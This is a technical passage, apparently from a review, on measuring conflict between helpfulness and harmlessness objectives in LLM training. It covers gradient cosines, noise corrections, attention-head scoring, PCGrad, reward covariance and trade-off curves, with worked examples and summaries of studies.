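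When a prompt has more than two possible responses, the cosine can take values between −1 and +1. In RLHF, suppose for simplicity that each response has its own adjustable parameter. The gradient entry for a response is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If a policy gives the four responses to prompt A, the question about household cleaners, equally often, the cosine is −0.71. For prompt B, the request for a home address, with three equally likely responses, it is −0.99. The cosine is correctly lower for B, but A's cosine depends heavily on the policy. It is −1 for a model that alternates between the full explanation and a refusal, and +1 for one that alternates between the vague warning and the list of combinations to avoid. For a model that always refuses B, both gradients are zero and the cosine is undefined. The cosine therefore can't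 be relied on to pick out B without also flagging A, regardless of which model is being trained.

### What comparing different pairs adds

For DPO, the cosine adds information beyond the labels only when it compares different pairs. Suppose first that the pairs in a batch are unrelated, so that their directions $h$ are perpendicular, and that these directions are equally long and the policy is still a copy of the reference model. If a share $c$ of the pairs conflict, the batch cosine is $1 - 2c$, which again gives no more information than counting labels. At the 53.83% that Li and colleagues counted in BeaverTails, it would be about −0.08.

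In a real network, the directions overlap. For helpfulness on one pair and harmlessness on another, the product of the gradients is

$$g_{H,1} \cdot g_{S,2} = (q_1 - Y_{H,1})(q_2 - Y_{S,2})\; h_1 \cdot h_2$$

The labels and the policy's current preferences determine the first two factors. The last factor, $h_1 \cdot h_2$, measures how much learning about one pair changes the policy's behaviour on the other. For example, a helpfulness label on A may favour the list of dangerous combinations over a refusal, and a harmlessness label on B favours a refusal over the address. If the network handles both pairs largely as a choice between answering and refusing, learning to answer A makes it more likely to give out the address. The cosine between the two gradients is then negative, even though A has a response that does well on both objectives.

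Researchers can therefore rank prompts by how strongly each one's helpfulness gradient opposes the average harmlessness gradient over a reference set. A strongly negative cosine means that learning to help on that prompt would make this model less safe on others. This is useful to know before training, but the ranking reflects how the model generalises. Innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones would probably rank high, even though few people would find them hard to answer.

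### Noise and the need for a baseline

A batch gradient is the true gradient plus sampling noise. In a network with millions of parameters, the noise in two independent batches is almost perpendicular, so it adds length to both vectors without adding much to their dot product. This pulls the measured cosine towards zero. Two batches of the same objective have the same true gradient, and so a true cosine of 1, but their measured cosine may be only 0.04.

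That figure provides a correction. Let $c_{HS}$ be the average cosine between helpfulness batches and harmlessness batches, and let $c_{HH}$ and $c_{SS}$ be the averages between independent batches of the same objective. If the noise in the different batches is independent, the cosine between the true gradients is roughly

$$\frac{c_{HS}}{\sqrt{c_{HH}\, c_{SS}}}$$

Psychologists have long used the same formula to correct correlations between unreliable tests. If both same-objective averages are 0.04, a measured cosine of −0.02 between the objectives, which looks like almost no relation, becomes −0.5, which is substantial opposition.

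The correction also explains why cosines from different studies are hard to compare. Suppose the average of 0.04 came from batches of 32 pairs. Batches of 768 would raise it to 0.5. The measured cosine between the objectives would then go from −0.02 to −0.25, even though the objectives and the model were the same.

The correction is sensitive to noise. If the −0.02 and the 0.04 are each uncertain by 0.01, the corrected value could be anywhere from −0.2 to −1, so a researcher has to average over many batches. The two objectives also need separate batches, because gradients from the same pairs share their noise. This is consistent with the lesson from the molecules if both batches are drawn at random from one pool of pairs that have both labels.

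Few studies of gradient conflict report how much gradients for a single objective differ between examples. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), a computer vision paper, compared gradients for different tasks on the same image with gradients for the same task on different images. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the variation between tasks fell entirely within the variation between images. The paper cautions that the comparison isn't direct, but the result suggests that two tasks may conflict no more than two examples of the same task.

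A count of negative cosines can mislead without a baseline. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents by combining reinforcement learning with distillation from the scores of a teacher, which was the same model with extra advice in its prompt. In a log from a simulated online shop, the gradients of the two objectives had a negative cosine in 1,322 of 2,741 batches, or 48.2%. The paper presents this as evidence that conflict occurs during training, but two unrelated gradients would give about 50%. If the batches were independent, 48.2% would be nearly two standard errors below that, so the count is if anything a faint sign of agreement. The right baseline isn't always 50%, either. An objective can't conflict with itself, but if the cosines between batches of one objective averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third of them would be negative.

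The cosine also omits the lengths of the gradients. When training adds a second gradient $v$ to a first gradient $u$, progress on the first objective changes by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}\cos(u,v)$$

In some of the *CORD* experiments on simulated household tasks, the weighted distillation gradient was typically only about 1% as long as the reinforcement learning gradient. Even a cosine of −1 would then reduce reinforcement learning's progress at that step by only about 1%. But the distillation loss would rise whenever the cosine fell below about −0.01, so an objective can get worse even when the gradients conflict only weakly. These calculations assume plain gradient descent. Yu, Wang and colleagues note that AdamW, a standard optimizer they also used, can change the direction of the step by rescaling the updates to individual parameters and carrying over momentum from earlier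 steps.

### Harmful data and the size of a cosine

A series of cosines measured in the same way is easier to interpret than a single one. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, provide such a series for a service that lets customers fine-tune a safe model on their own data. The customer's data may contain harmful requests with compliant answers. The provider holds a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers and computes a gradient from each source. The cosine between the two fell steadily as the harmful share of the customer's data rose:

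| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

This is good evidence that the cosine responds to real opposition between objectives, because the researchers controlled how much opposition there was. At 100%, one dataset trains the model to comply with harmful requests and the other trains it to decline them. It is hard to think of two more opposed objectives, yet the cosine is only −0.16. Noise may be much of the reason it isn't closer to −1, since the batches in the paper's training runs held ten examples. Both datasets also train some of the same skills, such as writing fluent English, which would raise the cosine. A cosine of −0.1 from a small batch may therefore reflect a serious conflict.

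The series is less informative about finding conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers varied the composition of a dataset and did not rank the prompts in it. The harmless part of a customer's data was also an unrelated task, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. The cosine of 0.02 at a harmful share of zero therefore shows that fine-tuning on a narrow task barely affected the safety objective at the next step, not that being helpful is compatible with being safe.

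### Conflict in particular attention heads

The cosine between two gradients can be near zero for the whole model even when the gradients conflict in some parts and agree in others. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines these differences among attention heads, the units in each layer that determine which earlier words to draw information from. Its method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores every head before safety training and then trains only the heads with low scores.

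The score needs two small sets of examples: 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 500 harmful requests from a dataset called WildJailbreak. It combines two measurements for each head $h$:

$$C(h) = \underbrace{\frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}}_{\text{gradient conflict}} \times \underbrace{\exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big)}_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

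The first factor runs from 0, when the safety and utility gradients for that head point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. To compute the second, Cai and colleagues switch the head off and measure how much the accuracy on the general questions and the refusal rate on the harmful requests change. They convert both changes to percentile ranks, written $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$. A head gets a high score if its gradients conflict and it matters more for general knowledge than for refusing.

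They then sorted the heads by score into four equal groups. For each group, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts, updating only the query projection of each head in that group. This keeps the number of trained parameters the same across groups, so differences in the results come from which heads were trained. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The first number in each cell is average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the second is the average percentage of harmful prompts that the model resisted.

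| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with highest scores | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Quarter with lowest scores | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

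In all three models, training the heads with the lowest scores damaged general ability much less than training those with the highest. It also made Llama and Qwen slightly safer. Mistral's safety was five points lower, so its smaller loss of general ability may come partly from less effective safety training. Training a random quarter of the heads came fairly close to training the lowest-scoring quarter, especially on Qwen and Mistral, and much of the benefit over training every head seems to come from training fewer of them.

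To test whether the score predicts damage, Cai and colleagues divided the loss in general ability by the gain in safety for each group. The correlation between this ratio and the group's average score was 0.95 for Llama, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.95 for Mistral. These correlations are high, but with only four groups per model, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In Qwen, the ratios from the highest-scoring group to the lowest were 1.10, 1.25, 1.01 and 0.15, a sharp drop in the last group rather than a gradual decline.

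The gradient part of the score did worse alone than the full score. When Cai and colleagues grouped the heads by gradient conflict only, its correlation with the loss of general ability was 0.96 for Llama but 0.62 for Qwen. Its correlation with the loss in MMLU accuracy per point of safety ranged from −0.13 for Llama to 0.67 for Mistral, while the full score's was at least 0.94 in every model. The cosine therefore accounts for only part of what CAST detects.

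The best heads to train also depend on the utility data. When Cai and colleagues calibrated the score on 100 grade-school mathematics problems instead of general-knowledge questions, the lowest-scoring heads were no longer the best. For Llama, the second-lowest group did best, with an average accuracy of 62.1% against 54.7% for the lowest. For Qwen, the second-highest group did best. They attribute this to the score underrating the heads that reasoning depends on, because switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning.

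CAST identifies heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, where safety training would damage other abilities. It doesn't identify which requests bring helpfulness and harmlessness into conflict. Its utility data consist of exam questions, which raise no safety concerns, so it measures the conflict between learning to refuse harmful requests and keeping the ability to answer unrelated questions, which developers call the alignment tax. One could adapt the method by computing each prompt's helpfulness and harmlessness gradients in only the high-scoring heads, but the noise in those gradients would need its own baseline.

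Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for conflict inside models, but they studied reward models and measured the activity of individual neurons instead of gradients. They found neurons that promote one objective and often suppress the other. A substantial fraction of the neurons served both objectives, and these had a disproportionate influence on the model's behaviour. This supports the idea that conflict is concentrated in some components, at least in reward models.

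### Gradient surgery and whether it helps

Interest in gradient cosines comes largely from attempts to remove conflicts during training. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, whose definition of conflicting gradients most later work adopted, proposed a procedure called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If two gradients have a negative cosine, it removes from each the component that points against the other:

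$$g_H' = g_H - \frac{g_H \cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}\, g_S, \qquad g_S' = g_S - \frac{g_S \cdot g_H}{\|g_H\|^2}\, g_H$$

Training then follows the sum of the two altered gradients. For example, let $g_H = (2, 0)$ and $g_S = (-1, 1)$, which have a cosine of −0.71. Their plain sum is $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_S$, so a small step along it improves helpfulness and leaves harmlessness unchanged. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. A small step along their sum, $(1, 2)$, improves both helpfulness and harmlessness.

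When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for a single DPO pair with conflicting labels, PCGrad's projection reduces both to zero. PCGrad would therefore not update the policy on such a pair alone, while a weighted sum would move it towards the chosen compromise.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues expected PCGrad to help when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss is sharply curved, so that a step improves the dominant task less and harms the other more than the gradients predict. In simulated robot manipulation, PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one benchmark and about 70% of the fifty in another, while a standard shared policy failed to learn half of them. The gains on image classification were smaller. For instance, adding PCGrad to an existing method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

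Two studies in 2022 cast doubt on such gains. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several related methods with simply adding up the losses, on image tasks and in reinforcement learning. No specialized method consistently beat the plain sum once it was combined with standard regularization and stabilization techniques used for single tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods work partly as regularizers, which stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

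Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained translation models from English into two languages at once. They varied the weight on each language to trace the trade-off curve, then plotted PCGrad and other specialised methods on the same axes. For French with Chinese and French with German, every method fell on the curve that varying the weights had produced. For French with Romanian, which had far less data, weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 beat all the specialised methods on new text. Xin and colleagues traced some earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines and failed to reproduce a few others. Tuning the learning rate on a coarse grid caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. Computing separate gradients cut training speed from about twelve steps a second to five, and Xin and colleagues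 got better results by using that computation for a larger model.

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the pairs of gradients that conflicted (had a negative cosine) in each pass through the training data and found that the count did not correlate well with performance.

More recent results for language models are mixed. SafeGrad projects only the customer's gradient and leaves the safety gradient intact. With 25% harmful data, its models gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful test prompts, compared with 37.5% when Yi and colleagues only mixed safety examples into the customer's data. Accuracy on the customer's task was almost the same. But SafeGrad also replaces the usual safety loss with one that keeps the model's full output distribution close to the original model's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from the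 projection.

Cai and colleagues also combined PCGrad with CAST. On Mistral, adding PCGrad shrank the gap in general ability between training the lowest-scoring heads and training the highest-scoring heads from 13 points to under 2. On Qwen, the gap stayed at about 18.5 points. PCGrad computed its utility gradient on general-knowledge questions that the plain training runs never used, so the comparison again mixes the effect of PCGrad with the effect of the extra data.

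The *CORD* experiments come closest to isolating the projection. Projection raised success on household tasks in all three training recipes, by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points, and on shopping tasks in two of the three. But each result comes from a single training run, and the details don't fit the idea that projection helps by removing conflict. In one shopping comparison, success rose from 55.8% to 59.4% when Yu, Wang and colleagues projected the distillation gradient only if it conflicted with reinforcement learning. Success rose further, to 62.7%, when they always projected the gradient, which also removed the part that agreed. In a test on household tasks, projection did better than the plain sum with batches of 32 responses (57.5% against 52.5%) but worse with batches of 128 (58.1% against 61.8%). A method that mainly reduced the effect of noisy gradients might well produce this pattern,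 though it could also be chance.

Researchers have nonetheless kept adapting the idea to preference training, as Chen and colleagues did for conflicting objectives. How much conflict there is to remove depends on the kind of training. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradient conflicts between tasks are common in small language models but rare in large-scale training, where the gradients are usually aligned or nearly perpendicular. That finding may not carry over to helpfulness and harmlessness, because *PiKE* concerns tasks with separate data, which a large network has the capacity to learn together. When helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree about the same pair of responses, the gradients for that pair are exactly opposed at any scale.

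## Measuring reward covariance under the current model

Gradients take a lot of computation and are hard to compare between models. In RLHF, a researcher can often work out the effect of the next training step from reward scores alone. They sample responses from the current policy and check whether the helpfulness and harmlessness scores rise and fall together. This method uses the same scores as the sign test but weights each response by how often the policy gives it, so the result changes as the model does.

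### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang consider a training step that raises a combined score $s$, such as a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, without moving far from the current policy $\pi$. For each prompt, the step picks the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

A small $\eta$ keeps $q$ close to $\pi$. This is the RLHF objective with the current policy as the reference and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, so it has the same kind of exact solution:

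$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\eta s(x,y)}\big]} \;\approx\; \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(x,y) - \bar s)\big]$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average combined score under $\pi$, and the approximation uses $e^{\eta s} \approx 1 + \eta s$. Responses that score above the average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying both sides by an objective's reward $r_m$ and summing over all responses gives the law:

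$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{+}}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m] = \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2)$$

To a first approximation, an objective improves if its covariance with the combined score is positive and gets worse if the covariance is negative. For several prompts, the same rule applies to the average of their covariances.

With $s = w\,r_H + (1-w)\,r_S$, the covariance for harmlessness is

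$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_S, s) = (1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(r_S) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_H, r_S)$$

A negative covariance between the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards means the two conflict locally, because a training step on helpfulness alone would lower harmlessness. A step on their weighted sum lowers harmlessness only if the weighted covariance outweighs the weighted variance of the harmlessness reward. Unless the two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated, some choice of weights improves both.

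The covariance is also closely related to the sign test. If one draws two responses independently from the policy,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_H, r_S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_H\, \Delta_S\big]$$

Conflicting pairs lower the total, but those with small margins lower it very little. The product of the margins is about −0.7 for the two refusals to give out the senator's address, and about −458 for the refusal and the purported address.

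Prompt B, the request for a home address, has three listed responses (the address, one refusal and the neighbourhood), and every pair of them conflicts. The reward covariance is therefore negative for any policy that gives at least two of them, and zero for a policy that always gives the same one. For prompt A, the question about household cleaners, the sign depends on the policy. The covariance is positive for a model that alternates between the vague warning and the list of combinations to avoid.

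The law is an approximation for small steps. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an exact version for steps of any size, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. This equation replaces the combined score with the ratio $\omega = \pi^{+}/\pi$ of each response's new probability to its old one. The covariance between $\omega$ and any fixed property of the responses then equals the change in that property's average.

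Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. They rewarded it only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, but most training prompts also included a suggested answer. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong one. The estimated covariances, summed over 100 updates, closely tracked the measured change in how readily the model followed wrong suggestions, which is good evidence that covariances estimated from samples can account for real training. But computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the exact version can explain a step only after it has been taken, while Lu and Jiang's version can be computed beforehand.

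### How the covariance relates to gradients

Suppose again that the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response on a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits $\theta_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. As before, the gradient of the average reward has entries $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, or in matrix form

$$g = F r, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

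$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how much a small change $\delta$ in the logits moves the probabilities, since the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} F \delta$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so $F$ turns such a change into zero and has no ordinary inverse. As *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) sets out, these are the only changes that $F$ turns into zero, and a pseudoinverse $F^{\dagger}$ undoes $F$ on the rest. The inner product of the two gradients under the Fisher metric is then

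$$g_H^{\top} F^{\dagger} g_S = r_H^{\top} F F^{\dagger} F\, r_S = r_H^{\top} F\, r_S = \mathrm{Cov}(r_H, r_S)$$

The covariance thus compares gradients, measuring distance by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the logits change. Training with this measure of distance follows the natural gradient, $F^{\dagger} g$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy, a natural-gradient step multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to one, as the KL-regularized step in the covariance law does.

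The ordinary dot product, which the gradient cosine uses, is different:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_H, r_S) = \sum_i p_i\,(r_{H,i} - \bar r_H)(r_{S,i} - \bar r_S), \qquad g_H \cdot g_S = \sum_i p_i^{2}\,(r_{H,i} - \bar r_H)(r_{S,i} - \bar r_S)$$

The component for response $i$ in each gradient has a factor of $p_i$, so its term in the dot product has a factor of $p_i^2$. A response with a probability of 0.7 therefore counts 49 times as much as one with 0.1 in the dot product, but only seven times as much in the covariance. When all the responses are equally likely, both measures weight them equally, so the gradient cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the rewards. For a policy that gives A's four responses equally often, both are −0.71.

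### Prompt A under two policies

Suppose a policy gives A's full explanation with probability 0.40, the refusal with 0.40, the list with 0.05 and the vague warning with 0.15. The covariance of helpfulness and harmlessness is −7.85 and the gradient cosine is about −0.99, so both measures show strong conflict. Now suppose training has made the list the usual answer, and the probabilities, in the same order, are 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10. The covariance shrinks in magnitude to −1.1, while the cosine rises to about +0.12. The two measures now have opposite signs, even though the rewards have not changed.

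The table shows the calculation for the second policy, whose average scores are 7.0 for helpfulness and 6.6 for harmlessness.

| Response | Probability | Helpfulness minus average | Harmlessness minus average | Term in covariance | Term in dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.10 | +2.0 | −3.6 | −0.72 | −0.072 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | −6.0 | +1.4 | −0.84 | −0.084 |
| List | 0.70 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.28 | +0.196 |
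| Vague warning | 0.10 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +0.18 | +0.018 |
| Total | | | | −1.10 | +0.058 |

The list is slightly above average on both objectives, and squaring the probabilities gives it enough weight to outvote the explanation and the refusal.

Each measure is correct for its own kind of step. A KL-regularized step on helpfulness makes the explanation more likely, because its helpfulness score is 9 and the average is 7, and this lowers harmlessness. A plain gradient step on the logits makes the explanation less likely, even though it is the most helpful response. The step raises the explanation's logit, but it raises the list's logit three and a half times as much, and the probabilities must sum to one. Harmlessness therefore rises a little. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, argue that the extra factor of $p_i$ in the plain gradient makes policy-gradient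 training slow to learn good actions that the policy rarely takes. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes plain gradient training as a "warped" version of the natural-gradient dynamics for the same reason.

Training a language model matches neither calculation exactly. The model has no separate logit for each response, and changing its parameters to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The Fisher inner product equals the covariance only if the network is flexible enough to shift the probabilities of different responses independently.

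The covariance also helps in choosing weights. With equal weights, a small step under the first policy raises helpfulness by $2.8\,\eta$ and lowers harmlessness by $1.4\,\eta$. Only a weight on helpfulness between about 0.37 and 0.39 would improve both. Under the second policy, any weight between about 0.17 and 0.59 would improve both. Equal weights fall within that range, so a developer who trains on an equally weighted sum would see both rewards rise and would not notice the negative covariance of −1.1.

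### The scale of the rewards

The sign of the covariance between two rewards doesn't depend on their scales, but its size does. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards. Two have a correlation of 0.98 and a covariance of 0.171. The third has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of the others, but its covariance with each is slightly larger, at 0.173, because it varies over a much wider range. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores have no common scale, so ranking prompts by covariance would be risky if the scores' spread also varied from prompt to prompt.

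Correlation avoids this problem. For prompt A it is −0.95 under the first policy and −0.36 under the second. But tiny differences in wording can give a set of near-identical refusals a correlation of −1, so a researcher needs to look at both the correlation and the spread of the scores.

The covariance can also change the size of the training step. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the average combined score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Hu and colleagues point out that the square of that standard deviation is the sum of the rewards' variances and all the covariances between them. A negative covariance therefore makes the standard deviation smaller and the update larger. For the first policy on prompt A, the sum of helpfulness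 and harmlessness has a standard deviation of 1.7, compared with 4.3 if the two rewards were uncorrelated. GRPO would therefore make the update about 2.6 times as large for the same gap in combined score. Prompts on which the objectives conflict can have more influence on training than their share of the prompts.

### Interference in training

Lu and Jiang tested the law on nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets covering mathematics, instruction following, code, safety and summarization. They compared nine algorithms for combining objectives. Five combine the rewards, for example with fixed weights, and four combine the gradients. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves.

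The most extensive tests used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The three rewards were for a correct final answer, a clear step-by-step layout and a response shorter than the average so far in training. Thirty runs covered the nine algorithms and Lu and Jiang's own method on three small models. Interference affected accuracy in 18 of the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of the ten on a Qwen3 model. The problems and reward rules were the same throughout, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Interference also occurred on a larger Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

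Accuracy might also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, so Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each objective alone. The model's final accuracy was 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward, compared with 0.359 when all three rewards had equal weight. Accuracy still fell by 0.059 from its peak in the single-objective runs, compared with 0.141 with all three rewards, so instability may explain some of the fall but less than half. The rest seems to come from shorter responses, which averaged 505 tokens after training on accuracy alone and 113 after training on all three rewards. When the model was trained on conciseness alone, it gave two-token answers and got everything wrong.

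### What the covariances flagged and missed

The size of the covariance tracked progress fairly well in some runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. The average covariance of accuracy with the combined score, multiplied by 100, was 5.7 during the rise and 0.91 afterwards.

The sign of the covariance was less reliable as a warning. The table shows five objectives where the sign either was a warning or should have been one. All the figures come from the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, trained with equal weights. Each covariance is between an objective's reward and the combined score.

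| Dataset and objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Mean covariance × 100 | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, helpfulness | 42% | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 44% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 29% | −0.01 | +0.33 |
| XSum, coverage of the reference summary | 2% | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| MBPP, programs that pass the tests | 0% | 0.81 | −0.14 |

Lu and Jiang's main example of a successful warning comes from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. Helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04, while the score for following instructions rose by 0.19. But the mean covariance was slightly positive, so according to the law, helpfulness should have risen slightly. The fall was also only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.03 across three seeds.

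Three of the objectives in the table got worse, but only coverage on XSum, a summarization dataset, had a negative covariance on many prompts. Coverage collapsed as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the share of programs that passed fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell. On both MBPP and MATH-500, the share of prompts with a negative covariance was close to zero. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its mean covariance was slightly negative.

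Lu and Jiang attribute the law's wrong predictions to the fact that it covers only a single step. But I expect correct single-step predictions to add up, as they did for Soubki and colleagues. If they do, an objective whose covariance is positive throughout training can't end below its starting point.

Soubki and colleagues used the actual change in each response's probability on held-out prompts, while Lu and Jiang used the combined score on training prompts. Gains on training prompts may not carry over to the test set, and learning from one prompt changes the responses to others.

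Gradient cosines did not signal a conflict either. Lu and Jiang measured the cosines between the objectives' gradients during the training of three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero, which they interpret as weak coupling without conflict. Noise in the gradients would also move the cosines towards zero.

To explain why interference depends so much on the model, Lu and Jiang turn to the shape of the whole training problem. They give conditions under which the combined score $V$ satisfies

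$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value. If $\mu$ is positive, training can't stall far from the best combined score. But their formula makes $\mu$ positive only if the model already gives the single best response a substantial probability, which is rare for long answers. They also found the quantities in the formula too expensive to compute for modern language models, so the explanation remains untested. Even a large $\mu$ wouldn't prevent interference, because the combined score can rise while one objective falls.

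### Adjusting the weights with COVER

Lu and Jiang also built a controller, COVER ("covariance-floor enforced reweighting"), that uses the covariances to adjust the objectives' weights during training. For each objective, it computes the covariance between the reward and the weight that the training update gives each response. The response weights account for clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. COVER keeps a moving average of the covariance and raises the objective's weight whenever the average is below a target. It never lowers a weight, but raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

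In single runs on MATH-500, COVER reduced the fall in accuracy from its peak on all three small models, for example from 0.20 to 0.04 on Qwen3. Results over three seeds on the Qwen2.5 base model were weaker. With a target of 0.15, accuracy fell by 0.165, slightly more than the 0.149 with equal weights. With a target of 0.40, it fell by 0.101 and finished at 0.435, compared with 0.358 with equal weights. However, the covariance never reached any target of 0.20 or above, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74% of the total. A schedule that didn't use the covariance might have done as well.

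A comparison on IFEval comes closer to testing whether the timing of the adjustments matters. COVER scored 0.714 for following instructions, against 0.676 for weights fixed at COVER's own averages, but its helpfulness was lower, at 0.729 against 0.764. On MBPP, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER instead of 0.141, though conciseness was somewhat worse. COVER didn't prevent the collapse on XSum, where coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weights had changed much.

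### How little the safety experiment tested

Lu and Jiang's rewards could hardly show a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset where one would most expect it. The helpfulness reward was a word count that reached its maximum at 120 words. The harmlessness reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for committing a crime could score as harmless. The average harmlessness score was 0.999 before training and stayed there, so the negative covariances on 44% of prompts probably reflect tiny differences in the classifier's output.

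Because of this lack of variation, COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to about 71%, although the harmlessness score had almost no room to improve. A covariance near zero can mean that an objective has stalled, that it has reached its maximum, or that the policy gives only one kind of response, such as refusals.

Lu and Jiang used simple rules for most rewards and avoided learned preference models so that scoring errors wouldn't affect their results. That makes sense for testing the law, but finding conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness requires rewards that measure both, such as the two reward models that Dai and colleagues trained. Errors in those models would also affect the measured covariance.

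The number of samples also matters. Under the first policy for prompt A, the list has a probability of 5%, so about two-thirds of groups of eight responses wouldn't include it. The covariance estimated from such a group would be based only on the explanation, the refusal and the vague warning, even though the list is the one answer that does well on both objectives.

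## Reading the trade-off curve, for all prompts and for one

Researchers train several models with different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness to find out where training could end up, not just what its next step would do. They then plot each model's average score on one objective against its average on the other. The outer edge of the points approximates the Pareto front, and its shape roughly shows how much the objectives conflict overall. But each point averages over thousands of prompts, so researchers still have to find which prompts cause the conflict.

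### Drawing the curve

The standard method is to pick several values of the helpfulness weight $w$ and train a separate model on $w\,r_H + (1-w)\,r_S$ for each. Li and colleagues did this in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They started every run from the same version of Mistral-7B and scored the resulting models on about 8,200 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

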